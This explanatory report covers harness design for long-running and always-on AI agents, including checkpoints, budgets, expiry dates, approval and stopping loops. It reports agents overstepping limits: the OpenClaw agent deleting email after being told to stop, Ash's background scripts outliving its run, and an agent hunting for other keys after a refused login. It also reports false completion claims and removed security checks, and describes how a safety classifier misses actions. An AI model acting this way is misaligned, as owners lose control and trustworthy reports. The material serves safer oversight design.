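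Faults can build up even when every change passes strong checks. If each of 93 accepted changes has a 1% chance of breaking something the tests don't cover, there is a 61% chance that at least one does. The "last good version" then contains the fault, so a harness should save every version that passed, not only the latest. When someone discovers the fault, they can find the change responsible by testing a version halfway through the history, discarding the half that can't contain that change, and repeating. With 93 versions, this takes at most seven tests.

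Checking for broken rules should also come before comparing scores, because an agent that breaks a rule, for example by training on the test data, may produce the highest score. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) found that a few attempts are enough to select a good piece of work, provided someone first removes the attempts that break the rules. Deciding which agent or model is better takes tens of runs.

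### Tying each test report to a version

Restoring a version creates its own risk, because test reports from the discarded version may still be in the history. In the encryption example, an old report led a model to put the bug back into correct code, even though the prompt allowed it to leave the code unchanged. To prevent this, Gao and colleagues propose that the harness label each report with the version it describes.

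The label is a hash, a short string computed from a file's contents. Changing a single character produces a different hash. Each report contains separate hashes of the code and the tests, an identifier for the test run, and the results. Before the harness shows a report to the agent, it computes the hashes again. If the code hash differs, the report describes another version, and the harness must rerun the tests. If the test hash differs, someone has changed the tests, so an earlier pass no longer counts.

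After reading a valid report, the agent can keep the code, submit a patch or ask a person for help. The harness tests any patch before it replaces the current version.

The researchers applied these rules to the revisions they had already recorded. Checking the code hash blocked all 46 cases in which a model had spoiled correct code after receiving an outdated trace. Testing each patch with private tests blocked all 19 regressions by the smaller model but missed two by the larger model, which only a further set of hidden tests detected. A matching hash proves that a report belongs to the code, but not that the tests are adequate. The researchers write, "Only oracle-covered properties are preserved", where an oracle is whatever is used to judge whether the code is correct.

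#### The guarded runs

Gao and colleagues tested how an agent behaves when a harness enforces the rules during the run, which replaying old revisions can't show. They compared two loops on 27 functions, starting from both the correct and the wrong version of each. The ordinary loop accepted every patch it could read. The guarded loop used only reports on the current version, accepted a patch only if it passed the private tests, and otherwise kept the code it had. Each run of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model had up to three steps.

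| Outcome | Ordinary loop | Guarded loop |
|---|---|---|
| Correct code spoiled, out of 135 runs | 13 | 0 |
| Wrong code repaired, out of 135 runs | 100 | 93 |
| Correct code accepted as complete, out of 270 runs | 219 | 211 |
| Wrong code accepted as complete, out of 270 runs | 1 | 0 |

The guard prevented every regression but also led to seven fewer repairs. This may be because it discarded patches that fixed part of a problem, so the model had to start again from the original code. A harness can reduce this loss by letting the agent work on its separate copy for several turns, even if some turns leave it broken, and testing the copy only when the agent submits it as finished.

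The success criterion, set before the experiment, required the guarded loop to accept significantly less wrong code than the ordinary loop and to lose no more than five percentage points of correct completions. It met neither requirement. The ordinary loop had accepted wrong code only once, which left almost no room for improvement. Correct completions fell by 3.0 points, but the 95% confidence interval extended to a loss of 8.5 points, so a loss of more than five could not be ruled out.

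The guard looks slightly better when judged by the final code. The guarded runs ended with correct code in 228 of 270 cases (135 + 93), and the ordinary runs in 222 (122 + 100). At these rates, the guard produces more correct code when more than 35% of the work is correct at the start, since 7/(7 + 13) = 0.35. This threshold is only a rough guide, because all 13 regressions occurred in three of the 27 functions.

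A guard also can't make up for an agent that is too weak for the job. On 24 bugs from real projects, Qwen2.5-14B completed five repairs in 144 runs without the guard, and four of them were wrong. With the guard, it completed none.

### When a model gives the score

Many tasks have no test suite, but a harness can still keep earlier versions and use a model's scores to compare them. *ACE* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) did this with an agent that edits presentation slides. After each edit, a second model gives a score from 0 to 5 for how well the agent followed the instruction and explains what is missing. If the score is below 4, the explanation becomes the agent's next instruction. The loop allows three rounds, and at first the researchers always used the final version.

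Of 53 tasks, 35 reached the required score on the first attempt. Of the 18 that went through correction, 13 improved, two stayed the same and three got worse. The researchers then added a rule to return the earlier version whenever the judge's score had fallen. This removed all three regressions and raised the average from 4.45 to 4.49. The average score for visual quality, which the rule did not use, rose from 4.02 to 4.06.

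Restoring earlier versions added little compared with correction itself, which had added 0.41 points. But the rule needed no extra model calls, since the loop had already recorded the scores. However, it can restore a better version only if the judge gave that version a higher score. When Jang and colleagues had two other models score the same 18 tasks, one model's scores showed two regressions and the other's showed three.

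### Actions that a checkpoint cannot undo

Restoring a checkpoint recovers the agent's work but doesn't unsend an email. Similarly, a refund is a second payment and doesn't fully undo the first. In the longer autoresearch run, the agent discarded 103 of its 126 changes, which was acceptable because each took about five minutes. If an agent tested 126 versions of a payment reminder by sending them to customers, and 103 were bad, it couldn't take those back.

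Before a loop runs unattended, someone should go through the tools it can use and sort their effects:

| Action | What restoring a checkpoint undoes | What should come first |
|---|---|---|
| Editing files in a separate copy | Everything | Nothing beyond the usual tests |
| Changing a live database | The code, but not the records | A trial on a copy, and a backup that someone has tested |
| Deleting data | Nothing, unless a backup exists | A move to a holding area, then approval for permanent deletion |
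| Sending a message | Nothing | Approval of the text and the recipients |
| Making a payment | Nothing | Approval of the amount and the recipient |
| Publishing code or documents | Nothing that others have already copied | Approval of the exact version |

The loop can often do most of the work before it reaches such an action. For example, an agent can revise a draft message twenty times while the harness keeps the best version, and a person then approves that one. For this to work, the harness has to hold the password for the mail or payment system and use it only after approval, because an agent that had the password could act without approval.

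Restoring a checkpoint can cause an irreversible mistake. Suppose an agent pays an invoice, records the payment in its notes, and then breaks something else. The harness restores the last good version, including the older notes. Those notes list the invoice as unpaid, so the agent pays it again. The harness should therefore keep the record of outside actions separate from the checkpoints, adding to it but never rolling it back. Many payment services also accept a unique identifier with each request and ignore repeat requests with the same identifier. The harness should create that identifier from the invoice so that it stays the same after a restart.

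An approval, like a test report, can go out of date. If a person approves a message to 40 customers and the agent then corrects the wording or adds a recipient, the approval no longer applies to what the harness will send. If the harness stores a hash of the approved message and its recipient list, it can detect the change and ask for approval again.

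## Running agents that have no end point

An agent that watches a mailbox or sorts incoming bug reports never finishes, because new work keeps arriving. Agents like this are now consumer products. OpenAI launched one such product, Dots, on 29 September 2026. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) describes Dots as personal agents that keep working across a user's apps after the user leaves the chat. At first only subscribers to the more expensive plans could use them, but OpenAI extended them to ChatGPT Plus on 2 December at no extra cost (Ortiz, *Dots opens up*, 2026).

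### How an always-on agent works

As Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) explains, an always-on agent is asleep most of the time, which means that the harness makes no model calls and uses no tokens. An event wakes the agent for a run, a single stretch of work. The run takes place inside a session, the transcript of messages and tool calls. It ends by saving information about what happened, and the agent sleeps until the next event. In outline:

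```
repeat until a person retires the agent:
    wait for an event or a timer
    load the saved state
    run the agent loop until the turn ends or a hard limit stops it
    save the new state
    deliver anything the user needs to see
```

Every run of an agent can end properly, with the right terminal state, while the outer loop that starts the runs never ends. If an agent runs every half hour, its log will show 48 successful runs a day, even months after the project has closed.

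Letting an agent sleep between messages also reduces computing costs. The assistants in *Always-on assistants that are asleep most of the day* (Baeke, 2026) run for a few minutes a day. Baeke decided against a permanently running container for each assistant because the assistant would spend 99% of its time waiting for a message. Between runs, the cloud service keeps a snapshot of each assistant's disk, so a half-finished spreadsheet is still there at the next start.

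veelenga, in *Autonomous agents that sleep*, separates the two parts completely. A permanent controller, which is ordinary software, holds the state and receives the events. For each event it starts one short agent turn, which does the work, returns a status line and exits.

Cloudflare's *Long-running agents* calls agents "durable identities, not always-on processes". On its platform, saved state and schedules survive a restart, but in-memory timers don't. This persistence makes an agent more reliable but also means restarting the machine won't end it.

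### The five parts

Anthropic lists five parts that surround the agent loop: an event inbox, timers, memory, permissions and an outbox.

The event inbox holds events that should wake the agent, such as a message or a notification from another program. In Anthropic's simplest version, a handler writes every event to a durable list, usually a database table, and a worker reads from it. The inbox also tracks each event's status and can discard duplicates. If each source called the agent directly instead, two events that arrived together could start competing runs, and a crash could lose an event.

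Timers wake the agent even when there has been no outside event. In June 2026, Anthropic added schedules to Managed Agents, its service for running agents in the cloud, according to Tech Times' *Claude Managed Agents Add Cron Schedules and Credential Vaults* (2026).

Memory carries information from one run to the next. OpenClaw, an open-source program for personal agents, stores this information in text files. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) lists a curated long-term memory, daily logs, and files of operating instructions that the harness adds to the model's context on every turn.

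Permissions determine what an agent may do with nobody present. Reynar (2026) reports in *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* that a Dot reads the user's apps with read-only tools when it looks for ways to help in the background. It has to ask for approval before sensitive actions. Anthropic's June update also added a vault that lets the agent use passwords and keys without seeing them in plain text.

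The outbox carries results to the user. A user would soon ignore messages from an agent that reported on all 48 of its daily runs. AWS's *Introducing Pizza Bot, an open source inbox for AI agents* describes a program whose agents contact the user only when they have finished or are stuck.

### Agents that set their own timers

A person can set a fixed interval between runs, or each run can schedule the next. Claude Code offers both. If the user leaves the interval out of a `/loop` command, Claude chooses a delay of between one minute and one hour after each run, with shorter waits while a build is finishing. According to Anthropic's *Run prompts on a schedule*, Claude can end such a loop by calling the scheduling tool with `stop: true`. If a run neither stops the loop nor schedules another run, Claude Code adds one about 20 minutes later, and ends the loop if that run doesn't schedule another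 either.

A loop with a fixed interval therefore continues unless someone cancels it, while a self-timed loop ends unless the agent keeps renewing it. The second default is safer, but how much safer depends on how readily the agent renews. Suppose each run schedules *m* further runs on average, and *m* is less than 1. The expected number of runs is:

```
1 + m + m² + m³ + ... = 1 / (1 − m)

m = 0.9      10 runs
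m = 0.99    100 runs
m = 0.999 1,000 runs
```

An agent never stops if every run schedules exactly one more. At half-hour intervals, it reaches 1,000 runs in about three weeks. If every run schedules two, the tenth generation will have 1,024 runs.

Claude Code allows at most 50 scheduled tasks in a session, which prevents that kind of explosion. But it doesn't limit how long tasks last, so 50 tasks that keep renewing themselves can run indefinitely without exceeding the cap.

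### OpenClaw and Headlong

On first setup, OpenClaw creates a job called "Proactive check" that wakes the agent every 30 minutes by default. Each time, the agent works through a short checklist. If nothing needs attention, it replies `NO_REPLY` and the user receives no message. Until recently, OpenClaw called these wake-ups heartbeats and gave them their own settings. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration* describes how they became ordinary scheduled jobs that the user can edit, disable or delete.

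Checks that find nothing to do still cost money. If each one processes 20,000 tokens, 48 checks a day use 960,000 tokens. At $2 per million tokens, that is about $58 a month. OpenClaw lets the user restrict a job to certain hours, and limiting this one to ten hours a day would cut the cost to $24 a month. It can also skip the check when the checklist is explicitly empty.

Headlong, which the Laude Institute and MIT released in August 2026, has no checklist unless the agent writes one. Laude Institute's *Headlong* (2026) describes the agent as never asleep. The main loop prompts the model to choose its next thought, given its past thoughts. A thought can lead to a command. A message from a person enters the same stream of thoughts as an observation, and the agent may answer it at once, later or never.

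Headlong also consists of runs that end, each when the model's reply contains no command or sets a variable named `FINAL`. The run then schedules its own next wake-up, so *m* in the formula above is 1 by design. Unlike OpenClaw's agent, which can find that its checklist needs no work, Headlong's agent always has a next thought. The Laude Institute calls the program alpha research software and advises people to run it in a sandbox with a dedicated API key that has a spending cap, which is the main limit on the bill.

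### What replaces a completion condition

Someone who sets up an always-on agent can still write down when it should stop. The instructions for sorting bug reports might read:

```
Task: sort new bug reports. Wake every hour from 08:00 to 18:00,
Monday to Friday.

End of each run: every report that was waiting when the run began
has a label, or 20 minutes have passed.

Nothing to do: if no report is waiting, record "no change"
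and send no message.

Budget: $5 a day for all runs together.

Expiry: 31 January 2027. A run may not change this date or create
a task that outlasts it.
```

The harness should enforce the time limit, the budget and the expiry date itself, so that they hold whatever the model writes.

#### An end for every run

Limiting a run to the reports that were waiting when it began lets it end, with later reports left for the next run. If a new report arrives every eight minutes and the agent takes ten minutes to sort one, a run that has to empty the queue will never finish.

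The time limit stops runs that get stuck. According to OpenClaw's *How automations work*, the scheduler ends a separate agent run after 60 minutes unless the user sets a different limit. The limit includes setup and delivery, and the clock doesn't restart if OpenClaw switches to a backup model.

#### An expiry date for every standing task

After seven days, a looping task in Claude Code runs one last time and then deletes itself. Anthropic says this "bounds how long a forgotten loop can run." OpenClaw deletes one-time jobs after they succeed, and a running job can remove itself, but its guide describes no expiry date for recurring jobs, so users who want one have to arrange it themselves.

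An expiry date can also end a task that someone still depends on. If a server monitor deletes itself after a week, the server goes unwatched, and the owner may assume from the lack of alerts that it is fine. A better design has the harness ask the owner a few days before expiry whether to renew the task, which also prompts the owner to consider whether it is still useful.

The expiry date won't stop an agent that can renew its own task. Anthropic advises users who need a task to last longer to cancel and recreate it before it expires. Claude creates tasks with the same scheduling tool, so an agent could do this every six days. To prevent this, the harness can make any task that a run creates expire on the same date as the task that started the run.

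#### A budget per day

A cap on each run doesn't limit total spending. If an agent runs every half hour, a cap of $1 per run allows $48 a day. A daily budget of $5 lowers that, but still allows $1,825 a year. Total spending has a maximum only when the task has both a daily budget and an expiry date. At $5 a day, a task that expires after 30 days can cost at most about $150.

The harness should notify the user when the budget runs out, because an agent that has stopped for lack of money otherwise looks the same as one with nothing to do.

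#### Permission to do nothing

A scheduled prompt arrives whether or not there is any work. If an agent makes 48 quiet checks a day and acts unnecessarily in 5% of them, it will take about 2.4 unnecessary actions a day. The prompt therefore has to make clear that doing nothing is an acceptable result. OpenClaw's sample prompt asks the agent to report only changes that need attention and otherwise reply `NO_REPLY`. The agent can also record "no change" without sending a message, and OpenClaw still logs errors as failures. Without these records, a user who receives no messages can't tell whether the agent found nothing to report or stopped working.

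Claude Code's own default is less restrictive. If the user types `/loop` with no prompt, Claude continues unfinished work and looks after the current pull request. When nothing else is pending, it runs "cleanup passes such as bug hunts or simplification". Anthropic bars Claude from starting unrelated projects and lets it push or delete only to continue something already authorised. But when a branch has no other pending work, the loop still repeatedly asks for general improvement, for up to a week, and in the experiments by Shukla and colleagues such requests led to security checks being removed from working code. Anthropic's sample replacement prompt is a better model because it ends by telling Claude to say so in one line if everything is green and quiet.

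### Agents of Chaos

The most detailed public record of always-on agents in use comes from Shapira and colleagues. In February 2026, they ran OpenClaw agents for two weeks while twenty AI researchers tried to make them fail. Four agents used the open model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own virtual machine, permanent storage, email and access to the chat service Discord. The agents could run any command and edit any file in their workspace, including their own instructions.

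The set-up went against OpenClaw's security advice not to give untrusted people direct access to an agent. The researchers also looked for failures without counting successes. Their cases therefore show that certain failures can happen, but not how often.

One agent kept replying to emails it had already answered, without any attacker involved. Its owner had told it to check its email and respond when appropriate, but nobody had specified when a message was dealt with. The owner first asked the agent to invent its own way of tracking replies, and finally restricted it to unread messages. The status field in Anthropic's event inbox serves the same purpose.

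#### The nine-day conversation

The researchers then tried to trap agents in loops. They told two agents, Ash and Flux, to answer each other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question. In the first version of the paper, dated 23 February, Shapira and colleagues reported that the exchange had lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens.

The revised version of *Agents of Chaos* puts the length of the agents' conversation at about one hour, not nine days, after which the agents stopped the scheduled jobs that kept it going. The project has been checking the paper against its chat and session logs, and collects proposed corrections in its *Suggestions*. The nine-day figure should no longer count as evidence that agents will talk to each other indefinitely.

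Even as first reported, the exchange cost only 12 cents, for 60,000 tokens at $2 per million. It was striking because two agents had apparently talked for more than a week before anyone ended it, but the correction removes that claim.

In an earlier incident, an owner saw two agents replying to each other, panicked and took one of them down. That exchange also turned out to be less than it seemed, because a person had been prompting the agents every few messages.

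#### Processes that outlived the conversation

The background processes, which remain in the revised version, are stronger evidence. One researcher, who didn't own Ash, asked it to write the time of its last check into a file and watch whether the file went stale. Ash started two shell scripts, both infinite loops, to update and monitor the file, and reported "Setup Complete!" When the researcher asked what would happen with ten such files, Ash correctly listed wasted resources and processes that would be hard to kill later, but it left the two scripts running and offered to build a larger version.

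During the exchange with Ash, Flux also scheduled a job to check for new messages indefinitely.

Ash's turn had ended normally, so a harness that monitored only the agent loop would have recorded a success. A token budget wouldn't have detected the scripts either, because a shell script makes no model calls. At the end of a run, the harness needs to list every process and schedule the run created and stop those that nobody has approved. OpenClaw now does part of this. After a separate run ends, the run history lists any commands still running, and deleting the run's session stops them.

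OpenClaw has also changed how an agent turns a repeated request into a schedule. The agent first states the task and its times in a plain sentence for the user to confirm, then runs the job once where the user can see the result, and removes it if that test fails. This is only an instruction to the model, so an agent with shell access could still start a script without asking.

The agents did not generally tend to keep themselves running. Given a large goal, they could have written a to-do list and worked through it at each wake-up, but they very rarely did. They mostly asked people for detailed instructions, even when told to act alone. In another test, a researcher asked Ash to keep checking its files until nothing had changed. Ash waited about three minutes, found no further changes and stopped.

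### What builds up from run to run

A single run can be harmless and still leave something behind for the next one.

#### Errors in memory

If an agent wrongly believes it has finished a job and writes this down, it will read the claim as fact on its next run. An agent named Ash came close to making this mistake. A researcher asked it to delete an email containing a secret. Ash had no tool for deleting email, so it wiped its own email program instead and reported that the secret was gone. Its owner found the message still in the online mailbox. When he asked Ash the next day to summarise what had happened and post about it, Ash wrote in the post that "Nuclear options work".

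*Multi-step SWE* showed that agents often make false claims of this kind. If an agent saves these claims to its memory, it will start many later runs with false information about the work.

Rewriting can damage a memory that was originally correct. Laban and colleagues found that models lost content over a series of edits, and an agent that regularly reorganises its memory file is doing much the same thing. Neither study measured agent memory, and many memory updates only add a line, which should do less damage than the large changes Laban and colleagues required.

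Agents write to memory often enough for small error rates to matter. Agents of Chaos' *How Three Bots Built Their Inner Lives* (2026) counts 71 writes to the long-term memory files of three agents, over 335 sessions in 22 days. If each write had a 1% chance of adding an error, the chance of at least one error would be 51%.

The best protection is for the agent to store the source of each fact along with the fact. If it stores "Invoice 311 paid, according to the bank record of 3 December", a later run has a place to check. The agent should look at the bank record again before any action that it can't undo.

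For a correction to last, the harness may have to start a new session as well as edit the agent's saved file. Ash once agreed to delete several researchers' names from its memory and told them the record was gone. It had removed the names from its saved files, but the current session still contained the whole conversation.

Memory also grows. One researcher asked two of the agents to remember all their conversations with her, and each created a file that grew with every exchange, without telling its owner. If the harness loads such a file at every run and each run adds 200 tokens, an agent that runs every half hour will have a file of 288,000 tokens after 30 days, more than many context windows hold. Osmani notes in *Long-running Agents* that models get steadily worse as the window fills, well before they reach the hard limit.

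#### Lost instructions

The risk of losing an instruction in compaction adds up over the life of an always-on agent. If each summary has a 95% chance of keeping a particular instruction, the chance that it survives 20 summaries in a row is 0.95²⁰, or 36%.

OpenClaw reduces this risk by prompting the agent to save important information to its memory files before compaction, and by sending the instruction files again on every turn. But the agent can edit those files too, so an instruction that survives compaction can still be rewritten. The rules on budget, expiry and permissions belong where the agent can read them but not change them.

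#### Goals that drift

Each run usually starts from the previous run's notes, so an agent can drift far from its purpose through small changes that each look reasonable compared with the one before. An agent that sorts bug reports might begin answering the easy ones, then fixing them, then looking for bugs that nobody has reported.

Ash and Flux were instructed only to exchange thoughts and questions, but they changed direction within an hour. Without being asked, they designed a protocol for coordinating agents and wrote a new skill for using it.

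Ashita Orbis' *The Container That Forgot to Stop* gives a longer example, though it is one person's experiment and a model wrote the summary. An agent ran unsupervised for 37 days and fell into posting rapid, repetitive messages that looked like progress. It noticed the pattern and wrote a note about it, but this didn't correct all of its later behaviour. A stagnation check didn't help because it measured activity and couldn't distinguish new activity from repetition. When the model subscription expired, the container kept running without a model.

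These cases show how drift can happen, but not how often it does. A simple precaution is to start every run with the original task, in the owner's words, and to treat notes from earlier runs as information about progress rather than as instructions.

#### Permissions that outlive their purpose

An agent may receive access to a folder of invoices for one quarterly report and still have it a year later. The access is no longer useful by then, but the agent could still misuse it if it makes a mistake or is manipulated. A scheduled job may also keep running after its human owner leaves. OpenClaw advises administrators to check for such jobs before upgrading, and deleting an owner now stops the job's next scheduled run.

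In OpenClaw, an ordinary settings change applies only from the next run, but withdrawing a job's authority ends a run in progress. The simplest rule is for every permission to expire when the task that required it ends.

Information can also persist after it has served its purpose. At the Laude Institute, the whole team shares one Headlong agent, Audel, which has a single stream of thoughts for all its conversations. If someone asks Audel what it has been doing with a colleague, it often answers, even though the team has told it not to. The team now assumes that anything one person tells Audel will reach everyone.

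### What operators report gaining

Always-on agents are attractive mainly because they can find work nobody thought to request. Audel once reviewed two colleagues' unfinished code without being asked and caught a model name that one of them had hardcoded. On its first day, it sent a team member a list of his eight outdated git branches, then wrote again ten minutes later to correct the count.

Others mainly value the convenience. In *My year with agents*, Cellini (2026) recalls sending a voice message from the sofa asking his agent to save an article, remind him to read it and add the idea to a list. All three were done by the time he picked up his phone again. He also describes a year of crashed installations and late nights in the terminal before he got that far.

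Running costs are falling, which makes more of this work worthwhile. On one benchmark of long coding tasks, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5.5 cost 78% less per solved task than Opus 5. On ordinary work the saving was 40%. OpenAI says similar efficiency gains allowed it to release Dots more widely, after at first restricting them partly because they need so much computing power.

Most of these accounts come from companies and people with a stake in the idea, and they describe successes without counting unwanted interruptions. In the most persuasive account, a person still controls the last step. Reynar writes that an early tester of Dots had forgotten to invoice a publication. The agent noticed, prepared the invoice, and sent it after the tester approved it.

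## Supervising a long-running loop and stopping it

The tester of Dots saw the invoice before the agent sent it. An agent that works through the night may take thousands of actions that nobody sees beforehand. Suppose it takes one action every ten seconds and a person reviews its work once an hour. Each review then comes after 360 unseen actions. If each action has a 0.1% chance of doing irreversible harm, independently of the others, the chance of at least one such harm is:

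```
chance = 1 − (1 − 0.001)^n

one hour,      360 actions:   1 − 0.999^360  = 30%
eight hours, 2,880 actions:   1 − 0.999^2880 = 94%
```

Reviewing every ten minutes doesn't lower these figures if the reviewer only finds harm that has already happened, but it does limit how long the agent continues afterwards. After a harmful action, the agent takes an average of 180 more actions before an hourly review, and 30 before a ten-minute one.

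An agent's mistakes are rarely independent, because one misread instruction can make every later action wrong. Compared with independent mistakes at the same average rate of harm, linked mistakes affect fewer runs but do more damage in each one.

### What approval changes

Approval works better than review because it comes before the action, but it is practical only if the harness requests it rarely. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers nearly a million tool calls made by customers' agents through the company's API. About 0.8% of them appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, the agent in the example would request approval about 23 times in eight hours if it needed approval only for irreversible actions, and 2,880 times if it needed approval for every action.

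The table assumes that all the harm comes from actions that need approval. The risk depends on how many of the harmful ones the approver catches:

| Harmful actions caught | Risk in one hour | Risk in eight hours |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 94% |
| 50% | 16% | 76% |
| 83% | 6% | 39% |
| 90% | 4% | 25% |
| 99% | 0.4% | 3% |

The assumed 0.1% chance of harm per action is pessimistic. If only 0.8% of actions are irreversible, it means that one irreversible action in eight does harm. If one in 100 did, the risk of harm over eight hours without any approval would be 21%.

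An approver who sees too many requests stops reading them. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and over time many stop paying close attention. The high acceptance rate doesn't prove carelessness, since most requests may be harmless. But if an approver's attention slips and they catch only half of harmful actions instead of 90%, the eight-hour risk rises from 25% to 76%.

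Auto mode replaces most of these prompts with a classifier model. Claude Code allows file reads and edits inside the project without a check, and the classifier judges riskier actions such as shell commands and web requests. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic leaves out the agent's explanations because a persuasive one could lead the classifier to approve something dangerous.

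Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than the user wanted, and it missed 17% of them (the 83% row in the table). With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to, for example because the user had approved something similar earlier.

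Catching more overeager actions would mean more false alarms. The classifier's fast first stage, by itself, missed only 6.6% of overeager actions but blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. A slower second stage rechecks whatever the first one flags and cuts false alarms to 0.4%, or about 12 in 2,880 ordinary actions instead of 245.

Claude Code stops the agent after three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in one session, and hands the decision to a person. If nobody is present, it ends the process. This limits an agent that keeps trying to get past a restriction, but it can also end a run in which the agent does nothing wrong. If Claude Code mistakenly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions, such a run would reach the limit of 20 after about 5,000 actions, or 14 hours at one action every ten seconds.

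### How people supervise agents in practice

Most unattended stretches are short. In Anthropic's data on interactive Claude Code sessions, the median turn lasted about 45 seconds. By January 2026, the longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than 45 minutes, up from under 25 minutes the previous autumn, though they later became somewhat shorter. An agent that takes one action every ten seconds would take 270 actions in 45 minutes.

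Experienced users approve less and interrupt more:

| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with every action approved automatically | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% | About 9% |

Anthropic interprets this as people switching from checking each action to watching for trouble. That fits the figures, but experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, where more goes wrong. Between August and December 2025, the average number of interventions per session among Anthropic's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

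People most often interrupted the agent to correct it or supply missing technical information (32% of interruptions). Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. On complex tasks, Claude stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. In an unattended loop, a question helps only if the harness records the run as blocked and notifies someone.

People seem to supervise simple work more closely than complex work. Some human involvement was visible in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows.

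These figures are weak evidence about loops that run overnight. The data on turns covers only interactive sessions, and a keep-iterating loop can join many short turns into one long unattended run. Anthropic also had Claude classify the actions, the reasons and the human involvement, and its privacy rules kept it from inspecting the underlying data by hand. A customer might also review an agent's work in a system that Anthropic can't observe.

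*AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026), a *Fortune* article drawing on interviews with users and consultants, gives some idea of how people supervise longer runs. Bret Greenstein, chief AI officer at the consultancy West Monroe, had an agent arrange a dry-cleaning pickup by email and confirm it through his doorbell camera. He would let an agent track the news overnight but was doubtful about letting it answer customer feedback.

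Breeanna Whitehead, who builds AI systems for executives, divides work into tasks an agent can do alone, tasks that need a quick review, and tasks only a person should do. One of her clients wanted to automate all his messages to investors. The agent wrote good drafts but couldn't tell when an investor was losing interest, so a person had to decide whether to send each one.

### The agent that kept deleting email

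On 23 February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, described how her OpenClaw agent kept deleting her email after she told it to stop. Goldman reported the case in *Fortune* the same day, and Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's posts and screenshot.

Yue had asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the harness compacted the history, and by her account the agent lost the instruction. It began deleting messages in bulk, and a comment in one of its commands read "Keep looping until we clear everything old".

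At 6:01 pm Yue wrote "Do not do that". A minute later she wrote "Stop don't do anything", and at 6:03 "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent continued. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini that hosted it. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she stopped the agent by killing all the processes on the machine.

A code change that OpenClaw's developers made within days, *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, suggests why Yue's messages had no effect. Besides the command `/stop`, the old code recognised only six messages as orders to end a run: "stop", "esc", "abort", "wait", "exit" and "interrupt". None of her three messages was on the list, so the harness probably passed them to the model as ordinary text, though the single word "stop" should have worked.

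The new version added "stop openclaw" and "stop don't do anything", and the release notes from OpenClaw (2026) also list "do not do that". The harness still requires an exact match, so it treats a natural message such as "stop deleting my email" as ordinary text.

Accounts differ on how many emails Yue lost. Goldman wrote that the agent had deleted her entire inbox, while Windows Central put the number in the hundreds. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete emails. One command targeted everything older than 15 February that wasn't on a list of messages to keep, so "entire inbox" is probably an exaggeration. All of these accounts depend on Yue's own posts.

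The cause is also less certain than the headlines suggest. Yue had removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files, but she said she might have missed one. Either way, the instruction to wait was only text, and the agent had permission to delete. It needed only read access to make suggestions, and with only that access its deletions would have failed whether or not the instruction was still in the model's context.

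After the incident, the agent apologised and saved a rule to its memory requiring explicit approval before it acts. Like the first rule, this one is only text, so it could fail in the same way.

### Ways to stop a loop

A request to stop sent in the chat competes with everything else in the model's context, including the original task and the history of work on it. It may also arrive late. According to OpenClaw's *FAQ*, a message sent during a run normally joins it before the next model call, so a command already running continues. Users can choose the `interrupt` setting, which makes any new message abort the run.

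Other methods don't depend on the model's response:

| Method | What it ends | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| A request in the user's own words | Nothing, unless the model complies | The whole loop |
| A stop command, such as OpenClaw's `/stop` | The current run, its queued messages and its subagents | Background commands and scheduled jobs |
| Ending the harness's process | The model calls made by that process | Separate processes, or a service that restarts the harness |
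| Revoking a credential | Access to the service it opens | Other work, and requests the service has already accepted |
| Switching off the machine | Everything on that machine | Jobs in the cloud, and local jobs after a restart |

In OpenClaw, users can easily confuse the second and third methods. According to All Things How, `/stop` in the chat ends the agent's session, while `openclaw gateway stop` in a terminal ends the program that runs the agent. If the program still responds on its network port afterwards, a second copy is running.

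Revoking a credential helps when nobody can reach the machine. Many mail providers let the owner withdraw a program's access through an account page on any device, which might have let Yue stop the deletions from her phone. Revoking the key for the model stops every copy of the agent that uses that key, wherever it runs. Some services keep accepting an existing login for a short time afterward, so the owner should check that access has ended.

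Where possible, it is better to end the agent's process before revoking its credentials, because an agent that is still running may try to work around a refused login. In one incident in Anthropic's internal log, an agent received an authentication error and began searching configuration files for other keys.

An agent asked to stop a job can also target the wrong one. In another of Anthropic's examples, a user told an agent to "cancel my job", and it tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else. A person stopping a loop should use the exact identifier of the job or process.

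Anthropic reported in its description of auto mode that it was not seeing models pursue their own goals in practice. That isn't a direct test of whether models accept interruption, so a stop should work even if the model doesn't cooperate.

### What can survive a stop

Ending the harness doesn't necessarily end the programs it started, such as Ash's two background scripts. For background commands, OpenClaw's *FAQ* advises the user to ask the agent to run a kill command, which depends on the model again. The owner can instead use the operating system's tools to list the remaining processes and end them. Running each agent in its own container or virtual machine makes this easier, because shutting that down ends everything inside it.

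Schedules and events can restart an always-on agent, so the owner has to disable them as well as end the current run. Switching off the computer may only postpone the work. When Anthropic added scheduled tasks to Cowork, its agent for general office work, a task that came due while the computer was asleep ran automatically when the computer woke, according to the notice that Willison quotes.

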